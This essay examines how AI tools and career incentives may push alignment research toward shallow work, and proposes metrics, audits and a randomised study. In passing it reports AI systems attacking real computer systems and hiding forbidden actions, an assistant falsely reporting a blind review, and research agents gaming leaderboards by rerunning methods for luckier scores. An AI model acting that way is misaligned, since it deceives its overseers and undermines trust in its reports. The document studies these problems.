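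Hill and Stein (2025) measured quality more directly in *Race to the Bottom*. Biologists who work out a protein's shape deposit it in a public archive along with standard measures of its quality. Hill and Stein predicted how important each protein would have seemed to researchers before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams, who finished faster and produced worse structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists at large publicly funded consortia, who had less to gain from publishing first, so fear of losing the race seems to be a large part of why the most important projects got the least careful work.

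AI assistants could make races to report a result first more common in alignment by making them easier to enter. When a developer releases a new model, dozens of teams can test it for deception the same week, and the second team to report a result gets less attention than the first. A researcher who spends another week on controls runs a greater risk that another team will report first than she did when only two other teams could have run the experiment.

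The third study, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), is about breadth. It measured how far millions of papers were from their authors' earlier work by comparing the journals they cited. Of the papers closest to the earlier work, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. A researcher who wants citations therefore has a reason to stay close to her earlier work. An AI assistant that explains a new literature might reduce the penalty, or it might only make researchers more willing to risk it.

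### Three months to show something

New alignment researchers often begin with a fellowship, and the one Kane described lasted 12 weeks. It is hard to predict whether such a short programme favours depth. Kane's team spent five weeks choosing a project, which left seven to carry it out, and a more anxious team might have taken the first idea that worked. But a fellow in week ten can't start another project before the programme ends, so her time has few competing uses and, by Duede and colleagues' reasoning, she should spend it improving the project she has.

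What happens afterwards probably matters more. If she can stay on for another six months, she has less reason to present an early result as finished. If she is applying for jobs in week 12, she needs something to show employers. A control experiment that ruled out a bad idea in week 2 gives her little to show, even if it saved two months of work.

One way to ease this pressure is to publish small results in a separate venue. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme that improved a tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Anthropic published it in a collection of short notes and asked readers to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The fellow got public credit without having to claim more than the evidence supported, and released the code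 and a longer post with further experiments.

Researchers who depend on grants face a similar problem for longer. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) reports that about 19% of applications to the UK's national research funder succeed, so an applicant needs about five attempts on average to win one grant. It also cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of American scientists said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Alignment funders may have different success rates, but an independent researcher whose money runs out in six months should face similar pressure. She has a reason to settle in a niche where she already has working code and knows how much evidence a paper needs. That narrows her work, and AI assistants would then let her produce more papers of the same kind.

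Funders have begun to limit volume too. In 2025 the NIH limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after finding that some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. This rewards people for choosing their best ideas, although a large laboratory can avoid the limit by naming different members as lead.

### Shorter horizons without cheaper labour

Alignment researchers also have a reason to hurry that most scientists lack. Many of them expect very powerful AI within a few years, and a result that arrives after that may be useless.

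For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain neural networks completely, by splitting them into components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor models' written reasoning may miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to work out why. Complete explanations have also proved difficult to produce.

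None of these reasons involves cheap AI labour, so it would be a mistake to attribute an increase in the team's projects after the change to coding assistants. Work on a shorter horizon can also still be deep. Tracing one incident to its cause can require every check a researcher can think of, because the developer may change its training based on the answer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Frequent measurement helps researchers notice when an approach is failing, but it also favours questions that are easy to measure. One commenter on the piece objected to choosing research by its expected impact at all, arguing that important discoveries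 often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world.

### Leaving unfinished work for AI

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that long projects are worth starting even when nobody expects to finish them, because AI researchers may eventually take over whatever agendas people have begun. For example, a theory of how rational agents make decisions might take people decades to develop. If they have clarified the questions, they can ask a future AI to continue from there and better judge whether it is going in a useful direction. If they haven't worked on the subject, they will have to rely on the AI's judgement about what to study.

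If this is right, researchers should focus on what a successor would need most: a precise statement of the problem, a record of which approaches failed, and a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. One commenter suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easier. A researcher who followed this advice would put off many experiments but could still do deep conceptual work.

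One commenter thought that short timelines still reduce the value of such research, probably by a factor of ten, because it takes time away from making existing systems safe. The same commenter worried that a flawed agenda could lead future AI systems in the wrong direction, and suspected that researchers like the argument because it justifies what they already do. Another pointed out that somebody has to give the AI researchers computing time, so an agenda that leading companies don't respect may never be continued. The reply was that outsiders can already use nearly the best models on their own projects, but this holds only as long as companies keep selling access to them.

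The argument also assumes that people will be able to trust the AI that takes over. If they can't, careful notes will help them check its work but won't make it honest.

### Limits on how much people can submit

Theoretical computer science has gone furthest in changing its rules. STOC, one of its leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem the conference expected in 2027: AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the solution, the subject or why anyone cared. Submissions to ICLR, the machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027.

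STOC's organisers responded with several rules, which they call experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must record a 20–30 minute video explaining the work. Only reviewers and the programme committee can see it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI but must disclose it.

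The limit of five papers per author rewards people for choosing their best work, but only if they would otherwise have submitted more. It doesn't affect someone who used to submit one paper and now submits four. It also gives people a reason to list fewer authors. Four colleagues who put all their names on every paper can submit five between them, but if each writes alone they can submit 20. The limit may also hurt students whose supervisor works with many people, according to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026).

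Public posting affects depth more directly. The organisers want complete papers instead of drafts rushed to meet the deadline. In the past, authors could submit a preliminary result in confidence and extend it before publication. Now rivals can read the preliminary version, so authors have a reason to hold it back until they have done more. They could also ask an AI to produce the extensions, which might make the paper longer without adding much thought.

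The video rewards understanding, which is harder to fake than a paper. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to appear on screen and give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. An author could read out a script written by AI, though a reviewer would probably notice. A more serious worry is that the rule could count against people who find it difficult to give a talk in English. A researcher can also understand a result without having tested whether it holds up.

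By November 2026, STOC had listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years and slightly above the 1,200–1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been far more without the rules, but it is hard to tell because no comparable conference kept its old rules. The rules' effect on quality will take longer to show, because the committee doesn't announce its decisions until February 2027.

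CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* allow computer vision researchers to submit up to 25 papers each, a limit that will restrain very few people. A new rule also allows each researcher only one paper on which no author has published enough to qualify as a reviewer. This makes it harder for people to add to the reviewing load without sharing it, but a newcomer can avoid the limit by adding an established co-author. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is still deciding what to do and is asking researchers for proposals until January 2027, according to Rabani, Canetti and Servedio in *FOCS community survey*.

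Gartenberg and colleagues suggest instead charging authors a fee that rises with each paper they have under review at the same time, so that prolific authors pay for some of the work their submissions create. The fee would deter a well-funded laboratory much less than a student, and it would also penalize people who write many good papers, so the editors offer it only as an idea for discussion.

### Reading three papers instead of counting thirty

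Limits on submissions don't remove the reward for volume, because an employer who counts papers will still prefer a longer list. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) repeats a saying about university administrators: "Deans can't read but they can count." A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, plus any earlier ones. Committees would also test how well the candidate understands the works, for example by asking for a blackboard talk.

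Some European employers and funders already judge applicants on a small number of papers. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that every hiring committee they have served on asked for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs they applied for did. The main German and Dutch research funders consider a few publications, and the European Research Council considers up to ten. Where applicants are judged on three papers, a fourth adds almost nothing, so they do better to improve one of the first three.

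The rule doesn't remove the reward for volume, because candidates choose which papers to show. Suppose the quality of a paper depends partly on luck and follows a bell curve. One researcher writes four careful papers, another writes twelve quick ones, and each submits their best three. The two candidates will look equally good even if the quick papers are worse on average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Asking about the papers in detail should help tell the candidates apart, since the second had less time to understand each one.

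Candidates can also adapt to whatever else a committee looks at. Fortnow expects people to word their statements about AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once employers start judging them on that use. Recommendation letters have also become less informative, because AI seems to write many of them.

An employer can make these changes without waiting for the rest of its field. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges mathematics departments to say in this year's job advertisements which kinds of work they will value, and then to hire accordingly. Similarly, an alignment company or fellowship could ask applicants for one project and the strongest evidence against its conclusion, which would give them a reason to run the control that might undermine their main result. Someone would still have to read the submissions. When Fortnow chaired a department, applicants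 had to submit only one paper, and Fortnow isn't sure it was always read.

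## How to measure whether research is shallow

Nobody can observe thoroughness as Duede and colleagues define it, so committees that want to reward depth, and anyone who wants to know whether AI tools are reducing it, have to rely on substitutes. These include how widely a researcher's projects range, how many she finishes, which checks a paper contains, and what happens to the paper later.

### How far the projects range

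Measures of spread need a list of a researcher's papers and a subject label for each. If p is the share of her papers on one subject, Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

It is zero if she works on a single subject and highest if she divides her papers equally among many. Entropy treats all subjects as equally far apart. The Rao–Stirling index adds the distance d between subjects a and b:

RS = Σ d(a,b) × p(a) × p(b)

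The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of subjects counts twice. Zheng and colleagues calculate the distance between two subjects from papers' reference lists. If 100 papers cite one subject, 100 cite another and 40 cite both, the similarity is 40/√(100 × 100) = 0.4 and the distance is 0.6.

Suppose two researchers, Mara and Jonas, have each written ten papers. The distance between deception tests and sparse autoencoders is 0.4, the distance between deception tests and debate is 0.6, and the distance between sparse autoencoders and debate is 0.8.

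| | Deception tests | Sparse autoencoders | Debate | Entropy | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Jonas | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.38 |

Jonas is broader on both measures. The table uses only subject labels and distances, so it would look the same whether Jonas tested every result on six models and Mara ran each experiment once, or the other way round. Zheng and colleagues found that average entropy among the scientists they followed rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025, and the Rao–Stirling index rose from 0.176 to 0.199. They warn that their results aren't evidence of better research, and the results aren't evidence of worse research either.

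The scores depend heavily on the subject labels. With the 26 fields that Zheng and colleagues used, all twenty papers would probably count as computer science, and every score in the table would be zero. A version for alignment would need a finer list, and somebody would have to decide whether tests for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming) are a separate subject from tests for deception.

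### Projects started, finished and followed up

Published papers leave out the projects that researchers abandon, so measuring how often researchers start and end projects requires a log. The log could record when each project began and ended, how many hours it took, and whether the researcher later returned to it with new evidence.

A researcher's completion rate is the share of the projects she starts that she finishes. Suppose she started eight projects last year and finished four, and this year she started 20 and finished five. Her completion rate fell from 50% to 25%. If she dropped the other 15 because she found nothing in two-day pilots, she is screening out weak ideas faster. If she dropped most of them halfway through development because something newer looked exciting, her effort is scattered. She can use the log to distinguish these cases only if she starts each project by setting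 a decision point, such as the end of the pilot, and records why she stopped.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) logs four research ideas that an autonomous system tried to carry out. Three ended early, and one, on detecting jailbreaks, led to a published paper. The recorded reasons for stopping, such as code that had drifted from the original idea, are more informative than the 25% completion rate, which is unremarkable for quick attempts. Reviewers still found the published paper's analysis limited.

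Better screening and shallower work can also occur together. In Duede and colleagues' model, faster discovery lowers the share of projects that researchers finish and faster required work raises it, but researchers develop each project less in both cases. The completion rate therefore can't show whether work has become deeper or shallower.

Time per project has become harder to measure. METR found that developers struggled to report how long a task took when they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If a researcher spends an eight-hour day supervising three agents on three projects, the time on each project could be counted as eight hours of agent work or less than three hours of the researcher's attention. Measuring how often researchers follow up on their projects avoids this problem, but it wrongly counts projects that needed no follow-up as shallow.

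### A scoring sheet for finished papers

A reader can look for specific checks in an empirical paper. The thorough version of the deception study included random seeds, more models, a held-out test and a control for a rival explanation. A reader can also look for an ablation, which removes part of a method to test whether that part matters, and a plan that the authors froze before seeing any results.

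Chen and colleagues used all of these somewhere in their study of automated researchers. The system permanently stored each agent's advance write-up, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. The operating system blocked access to the hidden benchmark. The team trained models on each human idea with three seeds. The team's ablations of the set-up were less thorough. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23.3%, but the team ran each condition only once and calls the result suggestive.

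A simple scoring sheet could give a paper up to two points for each check. The last column shows the scores for an invented paper, which reports that training a monitor on 500 examples raised the share of sabotaged code it catches from 60% to 90%.

| Check | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | One | Several, but only the average or best result given | Several, with the spread | 2 |
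| Models | One | Several from one developer | Several from different developers | 0 |
| Ablations | None | Some parts, one run each | Each main part, with repeats | 1 |
| Held-out test | None | New examples from the same source | A new source, unseen until the method was final | 1 |
| Rival explanations | None tested | Some tested, but not the most plausible | The most plausible tested and excluded | 0 |
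| Plan | None before results | Written first, but private or changed without explanation | Dated, permanent, with changes explained | 0 |

The paper scores 4 out of 12. Its worst omission is the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags all code catches every act of sabotage, so this one may be catching more only because it flags more code.

The total score can hide that omission. With an assistant, the authors could add models from three developers and repeat all the ablations over a weekend. Their score would rise to 7 even though nobody had looked at false alarms. One remedy is to cap the total at 6 until the authors have tested the most plausible rival explanation. Graders should write down what they think that explanation is before they read the authors' discussion.

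Expert raters won't always agree. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to rate 226 criticisms of machine learning papers. A good criticism had to rest on correct premises and cast real doubt on a main claim or its central evidence. The experts' verdicts correlated at about 0.6 on average. Counting the criticisms a paper receives would be a worse measure. In a collection of 23,215 criticisms by people and AI models, an AI grader judged that only 27% were good by this definition and that 45% didn't rest on clearly correct premises.

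The sheet also assumes that researchers did the checks they report. Kane's assistant reported a blind review that wasn't blind, and a grader who saw only the final paper would have awarded the point. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* makes the same argument about laboratory biology, where any group can claim to use randomisation and blinding, but the claim is useful only if others can verify it. Graders need the code and logs as well as the paper. Proofs and conceptual work would need a different sheet because they don't involve random seeds.

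### What happens after publication

Other researchers can test a result by rerunning the original code on the original data, or by replicating the study with new data or a new implementation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that independent replications are uncommon in AI and that researchers have little incentive to break published results. For now, then, the lack of a replication reveals almost nothing about a paper. *Epistemic Norms* argues that alignment researchers should routinely try to break one another's safety claims, and that this work should be rewarded at least as much as discovery. Several declarations on research assessment, reviewed in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), also recommend rewarding replication.

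AI agents could make it routine to rerun a paper's analysis. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reproduced 77% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers. Of the 420 failures, 60% came from data problems and 11% from the agent's mistakes. Another 11% occurred because the paper didn't specify its analysis well enough, which is the clearest sign of careless work by its authors.

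Agents have had less success with machine learning papers, which are closer to alignment research. In *RECLAIM* (2026), they reproduced the published number in only 72 of 400 runs. In another 76, they ran a faithful version but got a number too far from the original. Most of the other failures were the agents' fault, including 63 runs in which an agent rebuilt the method but never checked the result. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) also reports failures on several papers whose results its authors believe are rigorous. A failed rerun is therefore a reason to examine a paper, but it shouldn't yet count against it.

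A successful rerun isn't evidence of depth either. Rerunning the two-day deception study would produce the same 36%, because the rerun would leave out the same control. Reuse by other researchers is also weak evidence, because people may prefer a flawed benchmark with good documentation to a careful one without it.

Citations are easier to collect. The disruption index tries to measure whether a paper has replaced the work it built on. Let A be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only its references. Then

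D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

If A is 30, B is 10 and C is 60, the index is 0.2. If the paper had also cited one famous work that 900 other papers cite, C would rise to 960 and the index would fall to 0.02, although the research would be the same.

This is the main objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), since reference lists have grown several times longer over the past half century. Databases also lack references for many older papers, and a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) defends the index as a measure of whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, and suggests comparing collections of papers by the index's sign instead of its average value. In the example, the sign stays positive. But even a perfect version of the index wouldn't measure thoroughness. A careful replication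 will tend to score below zero, because people usually cite it together with the original.

### Polish and AI reviewers

Clear prose and careful figures used to be a weak sign of careful research, because few people would spend a week polishing a two-day experiment. AI can now do that polishing in minutes. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among AI-assisted papers, complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication.

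Polish still raises AI reviewers' scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers using each paper's source text and an AI review of it. The rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average without improving the science. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers also gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to comparable human ones. For the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, human judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%.

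The scores have other problems. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. They also found that, among 8,015 submissions to ICLR, an accepted paper had a higher human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, and a higher AI score about 71% of the time. This comparison favours human reviewers, because conference organisers relied on their scores to make the decisions. Those decisions are also an unreliable standard. When the NeurIPS conference sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

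AI reviewers do much better at finding specific flaws. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were not raised by any human reviewer. The AI reviewers typically erred by misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of long files and exaggerating minor problems. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of people, so a second AI reviewer adds less new information than a second person.

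Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a similar strength using 600 machine learning papers. The best specialised AI system caught 64% of the known critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. The study also ranked reviewers by how deeply they supported their judgements, but when the team repeated the procedure with the same instructions, the new ranking hardly matched the first. If an AI judge can't consistently rate the depth of a two-page review, it probably can't yet rate the depth of a research project.

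The most relevant test for shallow research is whether a reviewer notices that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the research logic of nearly 150 papers and found that automatic reviewers generally missed the resulting faults, though newer models may do better.

For now, AI reviewers are best used to list possible flaws for a person to check, preferably before publication. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) summarises trials at two 2026 conferences, in which 35% of theory-paper authors said that an AI review had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

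### Rewards, gaming and random audits

Once a measure affects careers, researchers will look for easy ways to improve it.

| Measure | An easy way to improve it |
|---|---|
| Spread | Join a colleague's paper on a distant subject |
| Completion rate | Log a project only when success looks certain |
| Follow-up rate | Split one study into three papers |
| Scoring sheet | Run 20 seeds and report the best five, or refute a feeble rival explanation |
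| Success of reruns | Make only simple claims |
| Disruption index | Leave out famous references |
| AI review score | Rewrite the paper until the AI approves |

Automated researchers have already tried the trick with seeds. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent just reran an existing method in the hope of a luckier score. One got into the top three on its leaderboard. The last trick in the table works because an AI reviewer behaves predictably. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points out that authors can optimise for those regularities once they can observe them.

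A random audit is harder to prepare for. Suppose a field produces 400 papers a year and has 800 hours for checking them. It could spend two hours on every paper, enough to fill in the sheet from what the authors report, or 40 hours on each of 20 papers chosen at random, enough to rerun code, read logs and question the authors. Publishing more would then raise a researcher's chance of being audited, from 10% with two papers a year to 46% with twelve.

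The audits would also give an estimate of the share of shallow papers in the whole field. If eight of the 20 audited papers were shallow, the true share would probably be between 22% and 61%. After five years and 100 audits, the margin would shrink to about 10 percentage points either way.

In *Randomly auditing research labs*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 laboratories. A lab's effort e ranges from 1 to 100, and its chance of confirming a false hypothesis is 0.8/(1 + 0.2e), which is 5% at an effort of 75 and 67% at an effort of 1. Labs that make less effort test more hypotheses, and the labs with the most positive results produce new labs that copy their habits. Without audits, nearly every simulation ended with effort at the minimum. Auditing 1.9% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations, at an estimated cost of $169 per published paper.

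Much of this success comes from the simulation's assumptions. Auditors could see which results were false, and labs in the worst third had to close. Every audited lab became more careful, as did the labs it came from or had produced, and this added care accounted for most of the benefit. Random errors of about 20% in the auditors' counts made little difference. Nobody knows whether real researchers would respond as the simulated ones did, and Barnett and colleagues call for a trial. Audits can't replace individual judgement in hiring, because most candidates would never have been audited.

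### A study that could settle the question

None of these measures can show on its own whether AI caused a change. That requires a randomised experiment like the one Anthropic is running with social scientists.

Studies should avoid the problems METR had when it asked developers to do about half of their tasks without AI. Many didn't want to take part, and one who did finished none of the tasks in the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. As one alternative, METR is considering giving each person AI for every task or for none. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would deter even more people from taking part and make effects harder to detect.

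A study of alignment researchers could instead let everyone keep the tools they already have. Half of the teams, chosen at random within each programme and career stage, would immediately get a large budget for AI agents and help setting them up. The other half would get the same a year later. Each team should be assigned as a whole, because colleagues share tools. The study would measure only the effect of additional AI, not the effect of using AI at all, but few researchers would now agree to a year without any.

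*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) shows why the comparison group matters. It followed 12 researchers through a 100-minute session without a control group or independent grading, so it couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure. It recommends that later studies record how skilled participants already are with AI and vary the training they get.

The investigators should publish their outcome measures and analysis plan before the study begins. The main outcome could be the depth of one project that each researcher names before she learns which group she is in. Averaging over all her papers would be misleading, because three quick notes would lower the average even if she finished the named project as thoroughly as ever. If she drops the named project, graders can score the record she leaves, and the investigators can report such cases separately. Secondary outcomes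 would include the depth score of one other finished project chosen at random, the numbers of projects started and finished, the spread of subjects, and the number of follow-ups.

Two experts would use the sheet to grade each project without knowing its group. An editor would first put all reports into the same format and remove names and mentions of AI, so that polish couldn't influence the graders. Afterwards, the graders would guess which group each project came from. If they were right much more than half the time, the blinding would have failed.

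An alignment study could use the same analysis as Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. They randomly chose about half of 31,020 preprints and emailed their authors AI feedback. They compared the two groups as assigned, whether or not the authors had opened the email, so that keen users wouldn't distort the result. Feedback raised the number of revisions within a month by 12.6%, or only one extra revision per 200 papers. Detecting such a small effect took tens of thousands of papers, so an alignment study, with far fewer papers, would have to look for a much larger one.

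For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Suppose that scores on the 12-point sheet have a standard deviation of 3 and the study should detect a difference of 1.5 points, so d is 0.5.

| Assumption added | People per group |
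|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 63 |
| Two graders with a correlation of 0.6, so their average has a reliability of 0.75 | 84 |
| Teams of three, with a correlation of 0.2 between members' scores | 118 |
| 15% of participants drop out | 139 |
| Adjustment for an earlier paper by each person, with a correlation of 0.5 between the scores | 105 |

The study would therefore need about 210 researchers. The correlation between graders comes from Ryu and colleagues' experts, who rated criticisms rather than whole projects. The other correlations are guesses. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many people.

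Several fellowship programmes and companies would probably have to take part. Grading two projects per person, with two graders spending four hours on each project, would take 3,360 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the grading would cost about $500,000, not including the cost of the earlier papers or the agents.

Adding a third group could test Duede and colleagues' explanation. One group would get agents only for pilots of new ideas, another would get them only for further checks on existing results, and the third would wait for access. Their model predicts less thorough projects in the first group and more thorough ones in the second. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a researcher who saves time on checks can spend it on pilots. But if thoroughness moved in opposite directions in the two groups, even modestly, enthusiasm for AI would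 be hard to credit as the explanation.

The study should last at least two years. Participants would need the first year to finish projects. The second would allow time for reruns and replications, and investigators could see who had returned to their results. The waiting teams would also have agents by then, so the later comparison should cover only first-year projects. Agents will improve during the study, so the investigators should record which versions each team used.
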